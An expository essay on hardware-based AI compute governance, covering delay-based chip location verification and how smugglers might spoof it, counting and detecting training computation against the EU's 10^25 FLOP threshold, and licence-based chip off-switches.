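Satellite positioning works badly for AI chips. GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes. They are also easy to fake, because a receiver calculates its position from whatever signals reach it and the civilian GPS signal is not encrypted. Brass and Aarne cite an attack that fooled a receiver for about $200, and another in which researchers from the University of Texas steered a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Faking the signal would be easier still for the owner of a smuggled chip, who controls the building, the antenna and the cable between the antenna and the chip.

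Europe's Galileo satellites can authenticate their signals. An unsigned implementation plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests using these signals as a supplement for data centres near a restricted country's border. But an authenticated signal proves only that it came from a satellite, not that the antenna receiving it was near the chip.

Internet addresses are no more reliable. An owner can send traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), which relays it from another location, so the regulator sees the VPN's address.

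### Distance from delay

Delay-based location verification does not ask the chip for its position. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. If the chip is at distance d, the challenge has to travel at least d and the reply has to travel at least d back. If signals move no faster than v, then in a total time t they can cover at most v × t. Therefore:

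d ≤ v × t / 2

The bound holds even if the messages took an indirect route or waited in a queue, because either delay only increases t. It uses only the landmark's clock, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

Light travels at about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum and at about two-thirds of that speed in ordinary glass fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds up to 100 km to the chip's maximum distance from the landmark by fibre, or 150 km at vacuum speed. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark if the signal went by fibre, and within 1,500 km however it travelled.

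If the landmark is in Singapore, the nearest undisputed Chinese territory is the southern tip of Hainan, about 1,975 km away, so either bound rules out Hainan and the whole mainland. The vacuum bound does not rule out the reefs that China occupies in the disputed Spratly Islands, the nearest of which is about 1,300 km from Singapore. A large data centre is unlikely to be hidden on a reef, but a regulator who wanted to exclude the reefs too would need a reply within about 8.6 milliseconds.

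| Round-trip time | Maximum distance by fibre | Maximum distance at vacuum speed | Is Hainan excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only if the signal went by fibre |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | No |

The time the chip spends signing its reply also adds to its apparent distance. If signing took 5 milliseconds, a chip in the next street could appear to be 500 km away by fibre. The landmark could subtract the usual signing time, but this would be safe only if no chip could sign faster than usual.

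A chip's response time can rule out places that are too far away, but it can't show exactly where the chip is. A 10-millisecond reply might come from a chip 900 km away, from one in Kuala Lumpur with a slow connection, or from one next door whose owner delayed the answer. An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but making it seem closer than the vacuum bound allows would require a signal faster than light. A chip legitimately in Singapore with a poor connection therefore looks much like one smuggled into Shanghai. Brass and Aarne propose that the regulator treat a chip's location as unverified if the chip cannot answer within a set number of milliseconds.

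Combining the bounds from several landmarks can narrow down a chip's position, but it also lets a cheat shift the apparent position by delaying replies to only some of the landmarks. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 experiment in which such delays moved it by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. If an attacker took control of a third of the landmarks, the shift could reach about 700 km. A rule that only requires the chip to be outside China is less exposed to added delay, which can make a chip fail the test but cannot help it pass.

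### Choosing the speed

The regulator must choose which speed to assume in the formula, and real internet connections make this difficult. Brass and Aarne used measured times to work through an example with a hypothetical chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka, about 400 km away. Messages took 4.665 milliseconds one way, so at fibre speed the chip was within 933 km of Osaka and could not have been in China. If a smuggler had moved it to Shanghai, the one-way time would have been 24.24 milliseconds and the bound would have been 4,848 km, even though Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. The regulator could not then have ruled out China, and would have investigated.

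The chip in Tokyo passes narrowly, because the nearest corner of China, beside the Russian and North Korean borders, is about 960 km from Osaka, just outside the bound. If the signal is assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the bound grows to 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai, and the chip fails even though it is in Tokyo. Installing a landmark in Tokyo would fix this.

Internet traffic often takes detours. Brass and Aarne describe a possible route from Moscow to New York that passes through Stockholm twice and Munich once, which increases the distance from 7,500 km to 11,050 km. They also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. After some experiments with real connections, they thought that a test that assumes signals travel at the speed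 of light in a vacuum might fail more than half the time to clear chips that are where their owners say they are.

One remedy is calibration. In the unsigned plan, landmarks regularly message each other to measure how delay relates to distance in their region. They then fit a curve that gives the greatest likely distance for each delay, with about 95 per cent of the observations below it. To reduce the effect of temporary congestion, a landmark would time a chip's reply about 20 times in a row and keep only the fastest result. The plan cites research in Europe that used 80 landmarks and had a typical error of under 100 km.

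But a calibrated curve describes the ordinary internet, and a cheat can instead lease spare cable from a telecoms company. This cable, known as dark fibre, avoids most of the detours and queues, so a chip using it can answer faster than the curve predicts and appear closer than it is. Brass and Aarne put the price of a line from Kaliningrad, in Russia, to Gdansk, in Poland, about 100 km away, at between $7,800 and $117,000 a month.

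Dark fibre cannot beat the plain fibre bound, because light travels no faster in a private cable. A cheat would need radio, lasers, satellites or the newer hollow fibres, in which light travels through air. No technology can beat the vacuum bound. The regulator must therefore choose between a strict test, which many chips will fail even though they are where their owners say they are, and a looser one that a rich cheat can pass. Singapore is far enough from China that a chip there with a decent connection should pass even the strictest test. The choice is much worse near a border. A chip in Kaliningrad could reply to a landmark in Gdansk over dark fibre in little more than a millisecond, and a chip that really is in Gdansk might take longer. For the same reason, the unsigned plan includes especially dense landmarks in Taiwan and South Korea.

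### What the landmarks would cost

Brass and Aarne thought that several dozen landmarks at most would be enough to check that chips were outside restricted countries. Continents far from China and Russia would need only a few each, while East Asia and Eastern Europe would need about one for every major city or subregion. Ordinary servers would be adequate. They estimated that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and that the whole scheme would cost under $1 million for several years. They expected that chip makers could add their part through software or a firmware update, because current AI chips already contain the security modules to hold a key.

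IAPS later raised its estimate considerably, to 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Even the highest figure is small compared with the secret chip trade that location verification would be used to police. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China secretly in three months.

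Existing servers can provide the landmarks. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia H100s that used Google Cloud Run, a commercial service anybody can rent, for this purpose. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) also cites H100 demonstrations as a reason to consider the method promising. These demonstrations are evidence that existing chips can take part without new hardware. They don't establish how well the method would work against an owner with dark fibre and a strong reason to cheat, and the arithmetic is not encouraging near a border.

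### What Google and Nvidia already do

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reports that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, and others in its data centres, for security purposes. It cites two people with direct knowledge of the company's operations, and Google did not comment. If the report is right, tracking works on a very large scale. But Google owns the buildings, network and chips, so its system does not have to cope with a dishonest owner.

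When Reuters published that report, Nvidia was saying publicly that it could not track its chips after selling them. By December 2025, seven months later, it had developed software that could show which country a chip was operating in. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the software as an option that customers could install, built on the GPUs' confidential computing features. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

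A customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings on temperature, power use and faults to a service that Nvidia runs. The program is open source and cannot change the server's settings. It also collects signed evidence, called attestations, from the GPUs, which Nvidia checks daily or on request. Attestations work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service still collects readings from an H100, but it does not produce proof of the chip's identity, although the chip can provide it. This gap matters because vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling H100s, according to a New York Times report that Transformer cites.

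It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes location. Nvidia's technical description explains the integrity check in detail and lets customers view machines grouped by site, but it does not describe any test based on communication delays. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system does use such delays, while TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify location during audits. If customers enter the site themselves when they register a machine, the system has proof of the chip's identity but only the customer's report of its location.

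In November 2026, Nvidia came under pressure over chips that had reached China. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, co-sponsors the bill to require location checks. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could carry out the checks. He summarised their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said they had never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

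Foster has an interest in the answer, and his is the only account of the conversation, but his account fits the other evidence. The H100 demonstrations used the chips' existing features, and Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in September CSET had also found signal-based checks to be the cheapest option.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its records feed audits by BIS. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The coverage is still modest, since a single leading AI developer may use 100,000 GPUs. According to TechRadar's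 *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

### Relays, false alarms and privacy

Lobbyists usually object that cheats will relay the signals used in location checks. Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that an owner could easily send the signals through proxy networks or disable them.

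Whether a relay works depends on which kind of reply the landmark times. Suppose a smuggler leaves a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for a GPU in Shanghai. If the landmark accepts an ordinary ping, the computer can answer at once, and the GPU appears to be in Singapore. If the landmark requires a reply signed with the GPU's key, the computer has to send the challenge to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, and wait for the signature. The round trip takes at least 38 milliseconds by fibre, or 25 at the speed of light in a vacuum, so the chip fails the test. An industry engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* also thinks the problem of false pings can be solved if the network connection is authenticated.

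Most GPUs cannot run the exchange themselves and rely on the server's CPU to send their messages. The unsigned plan therefore requires that the CPU pass on only messages the GPU has signed and be unable to copy the GPU's key or use it remotely. Without that protection, an owner could leave the CPU in Singapore and ship the GPU to Shanghai. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that having to disguise many thousands of chips would considerably deter a large data centre.

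Disabling the signal is easier than faking it, since the owner can just unplug the network cable. The chip then sends no signal, but neither do chips in transit, in storage or under repair. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that delay checks reveal little before chips go into service, and suggests using them as a first filter, followed by video or site inspections when something looks wrong. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly told Reuters that BIS does not know which exported chips to investigate, and that location checks would at least separate those that are very likely legitimate from those that deserve a closer look.

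That sorting is useful only if most honest chips pass. In a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 1 per cent would produce 1,000 suspects in every round of checks, and Hoefer warns that law-abiding firms would bear the cost of explaining them. The unsigned plan would flag a chip only after consistently bad results over hours or days. Repeating the checks works well against temporary congestion, but it does little for an honest data centre whose provider always sends traffic by a long route, because the site would keep failing for the same reason. Such a site needs a closer landmark or a visit from an inspector.

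Hoefer also fears that a tracking system would expose sensitive sites to hackers. Delay checks reveal less than a GPS beacon would, and they do not require access to the chip's data. For export control, a regulator could record only that a chip was outside the restricted countries and discard the timings. But a registry of every chip's owner and expected address would be valuable to a spy, however the regulator checked the addresses. Some customers also worry that a chip that can report its location can be switched off remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies that the US bill does not require a kill switch, and delay checks work without one.

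Hoefer's remaining objection is harder to answer with better measurements. A GPU in a Singapore data centre might be running cloud services for an American company, or an intermediary with ties to China might be using it to train a model. The chip would pass the location test in both cases. A Chinese customer could also rent it over the internet without moving it.

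## Measuring and recording what a chip computes

A chip that passes every location check may still be training a model that breaks a rule, so a regulator who cares about the model needs some record of the computation. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law that depends on such a record. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Ansari points out that the EU relies on developers to report their own totals, as the United States did under an executive order it has since revoked. Neither set up an independent technical way to check the figures.

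### Counting to 10^25

A developer can estimate the total from the number of parameters and training tokens. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and training takes three times as much, or about 6 FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion parameters therefore takes about 600 billion FLOP per token and crosses the EU threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

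A regulator can estimate the total from the chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the speed of an Nvidia H100 at 10^15 FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. For 10,000 chips:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

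The assumed utilisation can determine whether a model is subject to the extra duties. Suppose a company reports training a model on 10,000 H100s for 25 days. At 40 per cent utilisation the total is 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the duties do not apply, but at 50 per cent it is 1.08 × 10^25 and they do. A count of the operations could show which total is correct, whereas an invoice for chip-hours could not. Even an exact count requires a definition of which operations to include, because many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again, which can add a third to the total.

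### Counters that already exist

The H100's performance counters are the easiest source of evidence to use when a cloud company wants to comply, but the chip's owner controls the software that reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) note in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an unwilling owner could use this software to invent readings, or to replay readings from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. Signing the readings would help only if the owner also could not alter the firmware that collects them.

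Even an accurate count doesn't show which model a chip's computing went into, and the law applies to models. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer who claims that 80 per cent of a data centre's computing goes to inference and 20 per cent to training, when all of it is training one model. In the 29-day example, the counters would add up to 10^25 FLOP whether the claim was true or false. The developer could also describe one long run as several unrelated short ones.

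Engineers can get more detail from profiling tools, which record what each small program on the chip does. However, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that one monitoring scheme built on such a tool adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time. With that overhead, the 29-day run would take more than a year.

### Recognising training by its side effects

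Training also affects a chip's power use, temperature and memory in ways that software classifiers can learn to recognise. Ansari reports that such classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, using data such as the MIT Supercloud dataset.

Ansari cites *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) for that figure. The paper describes the task as distinguishing AI workloads across ten architectures, and warns that the result may not carry over to frontier AI in commercial data centres. The labelled data are described in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022). Researchers ran 3,430 jobs on MIT's own cluster of older Nvidia V100 GPUs and labelled each one. The challenge was to identify the type of neural network from about a minute of GPU readings, and the best of the simpler methods they tried got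 93 per cent right. Because all the jobs were AI training and nobody was trying to disguise them, the dataset cannot show how well a classifier separates training from other work, or how well it detects training that someone is trying to hide.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a chip's built-in readings can distinguish training from other work, which is the question regulators care about. They made 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia GPU, and recorded nine readings once a second. Their classifier identified whether a run was training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other runs. At that rate, a single check of 10,000 chips doing other work would produce about 300 false alarms.

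The researchers then spent five rounds trying to defeat the classifier, using 20 families of disguise. For each family, they trained the classifier on the other 19 and tested it on the one left out. Five families brought detection below 90 per cent. The most successful, called diluted LoRA, mixed ordinary inference with brief updates to a small set of added parameters. The classifier detected it only 43 per cent of the time. LoRA adapts an existing model and is a poor way to build a large one from scratch, so this disguise matters less for the 10^25 threshold than for rules on modifying models. All these results assume that the owner cannot tamper with the readings.

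Inspectors can avoid that assumption by using their own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million samples a second. Using five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power use at the end of each step, when the chip rewrites the model's parameters and spends most of its time waiting for memory. The four methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. Diluted LoRA was again the hardest to detect, but a rule based on the dip raised its detection rate to at least 98 per cent.

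*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training with a single power meter for the whole site, because putting a probe on each of 10,000 GPUs would be difficult. About once a second, the chips in a large training run pause their calculations to exchange gradients, and the site's power use falls. Software that tracked this rhythm as its speed changed detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but monitoring over a full day still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, this disguise raised the computation needed to reach the same quality by 93 to 267 per cent.

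These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated data, and real data centres may be messier. The method detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm also triggers it. Any classifier can also show that training is happening without showing which model is being trained or how much computation that model has already received.

### Snapshots of the model

Shavit's scheme would tie each chip to a particular model. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip and copy the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage. If the moments were predictable, the owner could load harmless parameters just beforehand. The firmware would also calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any number in the copy changes, and keep it where the owner could not alter it. The hash prevents the owner from later presenting a different copy as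 the original, and it does not expose the model.

The developer would keep a training transcript containing the settings, the random starting point, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved during training. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce the transcript that led to it.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, load the earlier one in each pair, train it on the recorded data and see whether they arrived at the later one. They would do this on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides had vetted and cut off from outside networks. The inspectors would learn whether the transcript passed without taking away the model or the data. They could then work out the total FLOP from the transcript.

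They would not need to examine every chip. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for a 30-day run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly the EU threshold. Shavit assumes that chips run at full speed, in which case the run needs about 3,800 of them, or 3.8 per cent. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the 3,800 will have at least one by the end. A chip picked at random therefore has a 3.6 per cent chance of holding evidence, and checking 62 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of finding some:

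1 − (1 − 0.036)^62 ≈ 0.90

Shavit puts a full year of such checks at 771 chips. At realistic utilisation, a cheater would need more chips, which would make sampling easier.

A snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit is not evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. The calculation therefore covers only runs that reach twice the limit. To catch runs at 10^25, a regulator would have to base the calculation on a limit of 5 × 10^24 and inspect about twice as many chips.

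The scheme's hardest problem is guarding against false transcripts. A developer might falsely claim that a snapshot shows a model's random starting values, before any training. Shavit would require every run to start from values that a published formula generates from a short seed, which would also stop a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones. Developers could also record a hash of their data and settings before they start, when they cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. But researchers have fooled earlier versions of the re-running test, and Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem.

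The firmware cannot reliably distinguish a training run from other work, such as a climate simulation, so Shavit would exempt some chips used for such work from logging until someone finds a reliable way to do so. This leaves another gap, because an owner with 10,000 exempt H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month. Scher and Thiergart rate logging as moderately feasible and expect it to take one to five years.

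### Results that do not repeat exactly

Another difficulty with re-running is that the same training step can give slightly different results each time. Chips round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it gets 1,004, rounds to 1,000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of arithmetic units, and the order of the additions can depend on which units finish first. Over many steps, the results of two runs diverge, even if both were carried out honestly.

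In Shavit's scheme, inspectors would accept a checkpoint that was close enough to the recorded one. Setting the tolerance too tight would lead them to accuse honest developers, but loosening it would make forgery easier.

Developers can remove the drift by fixing the order of every operation. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose developers did this for the whole training run, across many machines. Anyone can replay a single step on one ordinary computer, even one with different hardware, and get the same result to the last bit. Replaying the whole run would be too much for any one auditor, so many auditors each check some of the steps. Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replays, and reports little extra work for the developer on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Both projects show that re-running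 is practical for small models whose developers want to be checked. Neither addresses a developer who reports one run and hides another, which is why Shavit's proposal needs the chips to take snapshots.

Inference has the same rounding problem. *IMMACULATE* (2026) allows for it, and audits only a random sample of a company's answers to keep costs down. If the company cheats on a tenth of requests and the test detects 1 per cent of the false answers, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95 per cent chance of catching the company.

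Cryptography might eventually make re-running unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the inputs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes such a proof as too computationally demanding for the full training of a large language model, and instead proves how well the finished model scores on text that the auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the covered operations took 131 seconds to prove. But a score does not show how much computation the training took, so an auditor cannot use it to check whether a model crossed 10^25 FLOP.

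### What the guarantee processor would monitor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a guarantee processor that would sit in the same sealed enclosure as the AI chip and monitor it continuously, rather than through occasional snapshots. In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through a point that the guarantee processor can read. The processor could also read the chip's memory, performance counters and power use and compare them, so a cheater would have to falsify all of these consistently.

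The developer's software would declare each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and the guarantee processor would recalculate a random part of the result, so it would not have to rely on the AI chip's own record of its work. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be as powerful as one of the 192 processing blocks in an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, or about half a per cent of the GPU's computing power. They think the network card is the best place to start, because data-centre owners can replace it without a redesign of the GPU.

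### Adding up without counting twice

Adding up FLOP over many chips can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP of work and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 to that and get 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 FLOP of work.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by giving each chip a separate entry. B's message carries a log that reads "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". When the message arrives, A's guarantee processor compares the log with its own and keeps the higher number for each chip instead of adding the two numbers together. It already has 2,000 for A, so it adds only the entry for B.

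Every message between chips would carry such a log. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that the chips already exchange. In the 29-day example, the finished model would come with 10,000 entries, each recording about 10^21 FLOP. The log includes everything a chip has done since it was last switched on, so operators would have to restart chips between jobs to avoid counting one model's computation toward another's total.

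A developer could hide computation by training a model to just below the limit, exporting it from the system, and bringing it back disguised as training data for a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect incoming data and publish its hash, or that the guarantee processor admit only data whose hash is several months old. If the system stopped each run at 10^26 FLOP and admitted outside data only after three months, reaching 10^27 this way would take ten rounds and at least 30 months. Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation, but the log would record them.

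FLOP are unusually easy to summarise, but a rule about how a developer trained a model might require a list of every operation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this list would grow by roughly 10 KB a second per chip. For 100,000 chips, that is 1 GB a second.

### Changing the rules and certifying the result

The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough of the agreed parties had signed them. A treaty might require signatures from five of seven governments for a new rule and from four for a small change to a threshold. An update could change who must approve later updates, so a majority could use one vote to entrench itself. If the processor only certifies what the chip has done, owners can install updates when they like, because each certificate shows which rules it covers, but forcing an update on an unwilling owner requires the power to stop the chip.

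Certificates would start as detailed signed receipts, such as "chips A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to this result". Guarantee processors would add these up and then reduce the total to a single statement, such as "this model took less than 10^25 FLOP". The regulator would see only that statement, not the exact total, the model's design or its data. Receipts could also contain hashes of the training data, so that a developer could later prove which data a model was trained on.

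A developer that also wanted to prove it had not trained a forbidden model would need receipts for everything its chips had done, with a total that matched what the data centre could do. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP in a 30-day month. If the receipts came to 6 × 10^24, the developer would have to explain the difference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking such totals independently with power meters, but lists estimating a workload's best possible utilisation as a problem that still needs research. The uncertainty in the 25-day example therefore arises whenever an inspector has to infer computation from outside the chip.

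Some claims cannot be certified this way. Nobody can yet define "safe" precisely enough for a processor to check it, and the operations on a chip do not reveal a user's intentions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* cites both problems among its reasons for abandoning the original idea of a device that would enforce every rule by itself, without reporting to anyone.

The working prototypes cover only parts of the design. Petrie and Aarne mention one that measures a chip's power use in fine detail but records far less than an interlock would. They also describe software from the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security that uses the security features of existing processors to sign a record of the code and data in a training run. The software can prove what a developer ran with it installed, but the developer can still run something else without it. Petrie and Aarne thought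 that an outside group could build a working version of the whole system for $10 million to $100 million. In April 2026, Ansari still listed on-chip metering as needing research and development.

### Runs spread over many chips and sites

Reinforcement learning makes all these records harder to interpret. A developer might use 6 × 10^24 FLOP to generate attempts at problems and 4 × 10^24 to adjust the model's parameters. A perfect classifier would correctly label the chips generating attempts "inference", so a regulator who counted only training chips would miss 60 per cent of the work. Shavit's scheme also has trouble, because a developer cannot commit in advance to training data that the model has not yet generated. The guarantee processor does better, since each attempt would arrive at the training chips with its log attached, but Petrie and Aarne concede that work whose results a chip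 never sends, such as a failed attempt, might not be counted.

A developer might also split a run between two sites so that each performs only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the sites belong to different cloud companies, each company would have to recognise its share as training and share that information with the other. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors could treat all the owners as one, but for the run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a pool of 10 million H100s would then require 77,200 inspections a year instead of 771. Shavit estimated that chips three times as fast would require 232,000 inspections a year, which would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

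Guarantee processors would work regardless of the distance between sites, because the logs travel with the gradients. A site whose chips lacked these processors would be harder to deal with. Its gradients would count as outside data, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that delaying such data by even a few seconds might be enough to deter parallel runs. That delay would make ordinary training impractically slow, but pods that used DiLoCo to synchronise every ten minutes would lose only a few seconds each time. The regulator would have to rely on the log, where 200 GB of unexplained data arriving every ten minutes would be hard to miss.

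## Licences and off-switches

A record of computation can show that a developer has passed a limit, but an operating licence would also let a regulator stop the developer's chips. The licence is a signed permission that expires unless somebody renews it, and a chip without a current one slows down or halts. The regulator therefore doesn't have to send an "off" signal, which a smuggler could block by unplugging a cable. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

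### The licence cycle

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that starts up with an allowance of zero. The chip generates a random number, which its owner passes to the licensing authority. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number, and the owner loads the licence onto the chip. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key, confirms that the number is the one it generated, and adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation uses one unit. At zero the chip stops, and the owner has to start again with a new number.

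Like the challenge in attestation, the random number prevents replays, so an owner cannot keep loading the same licence. The number is 128 bits long, so even with the 36 trillion past licences that Petrie assumes, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10^25. The messages are small enough to carry on a memory stick, so the scheme also works for chips with no internet connection.

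O'Gara and colleagues list possible units for the allowance, including running time, energy, multiplications and data moved to memory, and suggest that counting several at once would make tampering harder. An earlier paper, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), uses clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because any AI chip can count them. A cycle counter can't distinguish training from inference, but that distinction isn't needed for a licence that only turns the chip on or off.

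The example licence in that paper allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.8 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about six and a half days. Renewing once a week would suit most owners, but thieves could do a lot of computation in that time. If they stole 10,000 H100s with fresh licences and ran them at 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could perform 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP before they stopped, more than twice the ceiling on training runs in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. To keep a theft of that size below the ceiling, licences would have to expire in less than three days.

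### Slowing, stopping and stopping in 10,000 places

Researchers at RAND set out a version called "Offline Licensing" in 2024. Ansari reports that a GPU would drop to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expired. The H100's existing counters could measure usage if designers added circuits to hold a maximum set by the licence.

A chip slowed to 1 per cent of its normal speed can still run diagnostics and load a late licence, so a delay in the paperwork would not leave an honest owner with an unusable machine. But a large cluster could still do a lot of computation at that speed. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only about 290 days to reach the draft treaty's threshold of 10^24.

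Petrie's firmware design stops the chip completely, and its main advantage is that it could be ready soon. It needs a chip that checks its firmware's signature, blocks the reinstallation of old versions, and has memory the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 meets all three conditions. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version would take six months, and chips with stronger hardware protection would take two to four years.

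A firmware update could also reach chips already in use, if their owners install it. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. That might persuade a cloud company, but a smuggler who already has the chips would have no reason to comply.

This design normally uses serial numbers instead of random numbers. Each licence names one chip, and the chip accepts only a serial number higher than the last one it used. It must keep that number through a power cut, and the safest place to record it is in spare fuses. Petrie guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds of these. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and each licence used one, licences would have to last 18 days on average to cover five years. Three-day licences would take about 600 fuses. A regulator who wanted licences that short might have to use Petrie's alternative, in which the chip sends out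 a random number.

Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes issuing new licences only after the chip provides signed proof that it has used its old ones.

The firmware design has a single point of failure, because one flawed official release, like the driver that undid Nvidia's mining limit, would unlock every chip that could still load it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also proposes periodic authorisation for chips, but acknowledges that firmware measures will not provide perfect security. It proposes using them alongside export controls to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

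Petrie's embedded design tries to remove the single point of failure by spreading thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each block generates its own number, checks its own licence and keeps its own count. Without a licence, it withholds a small operation, such as an addition or a switch that sends data left or right. A thief would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

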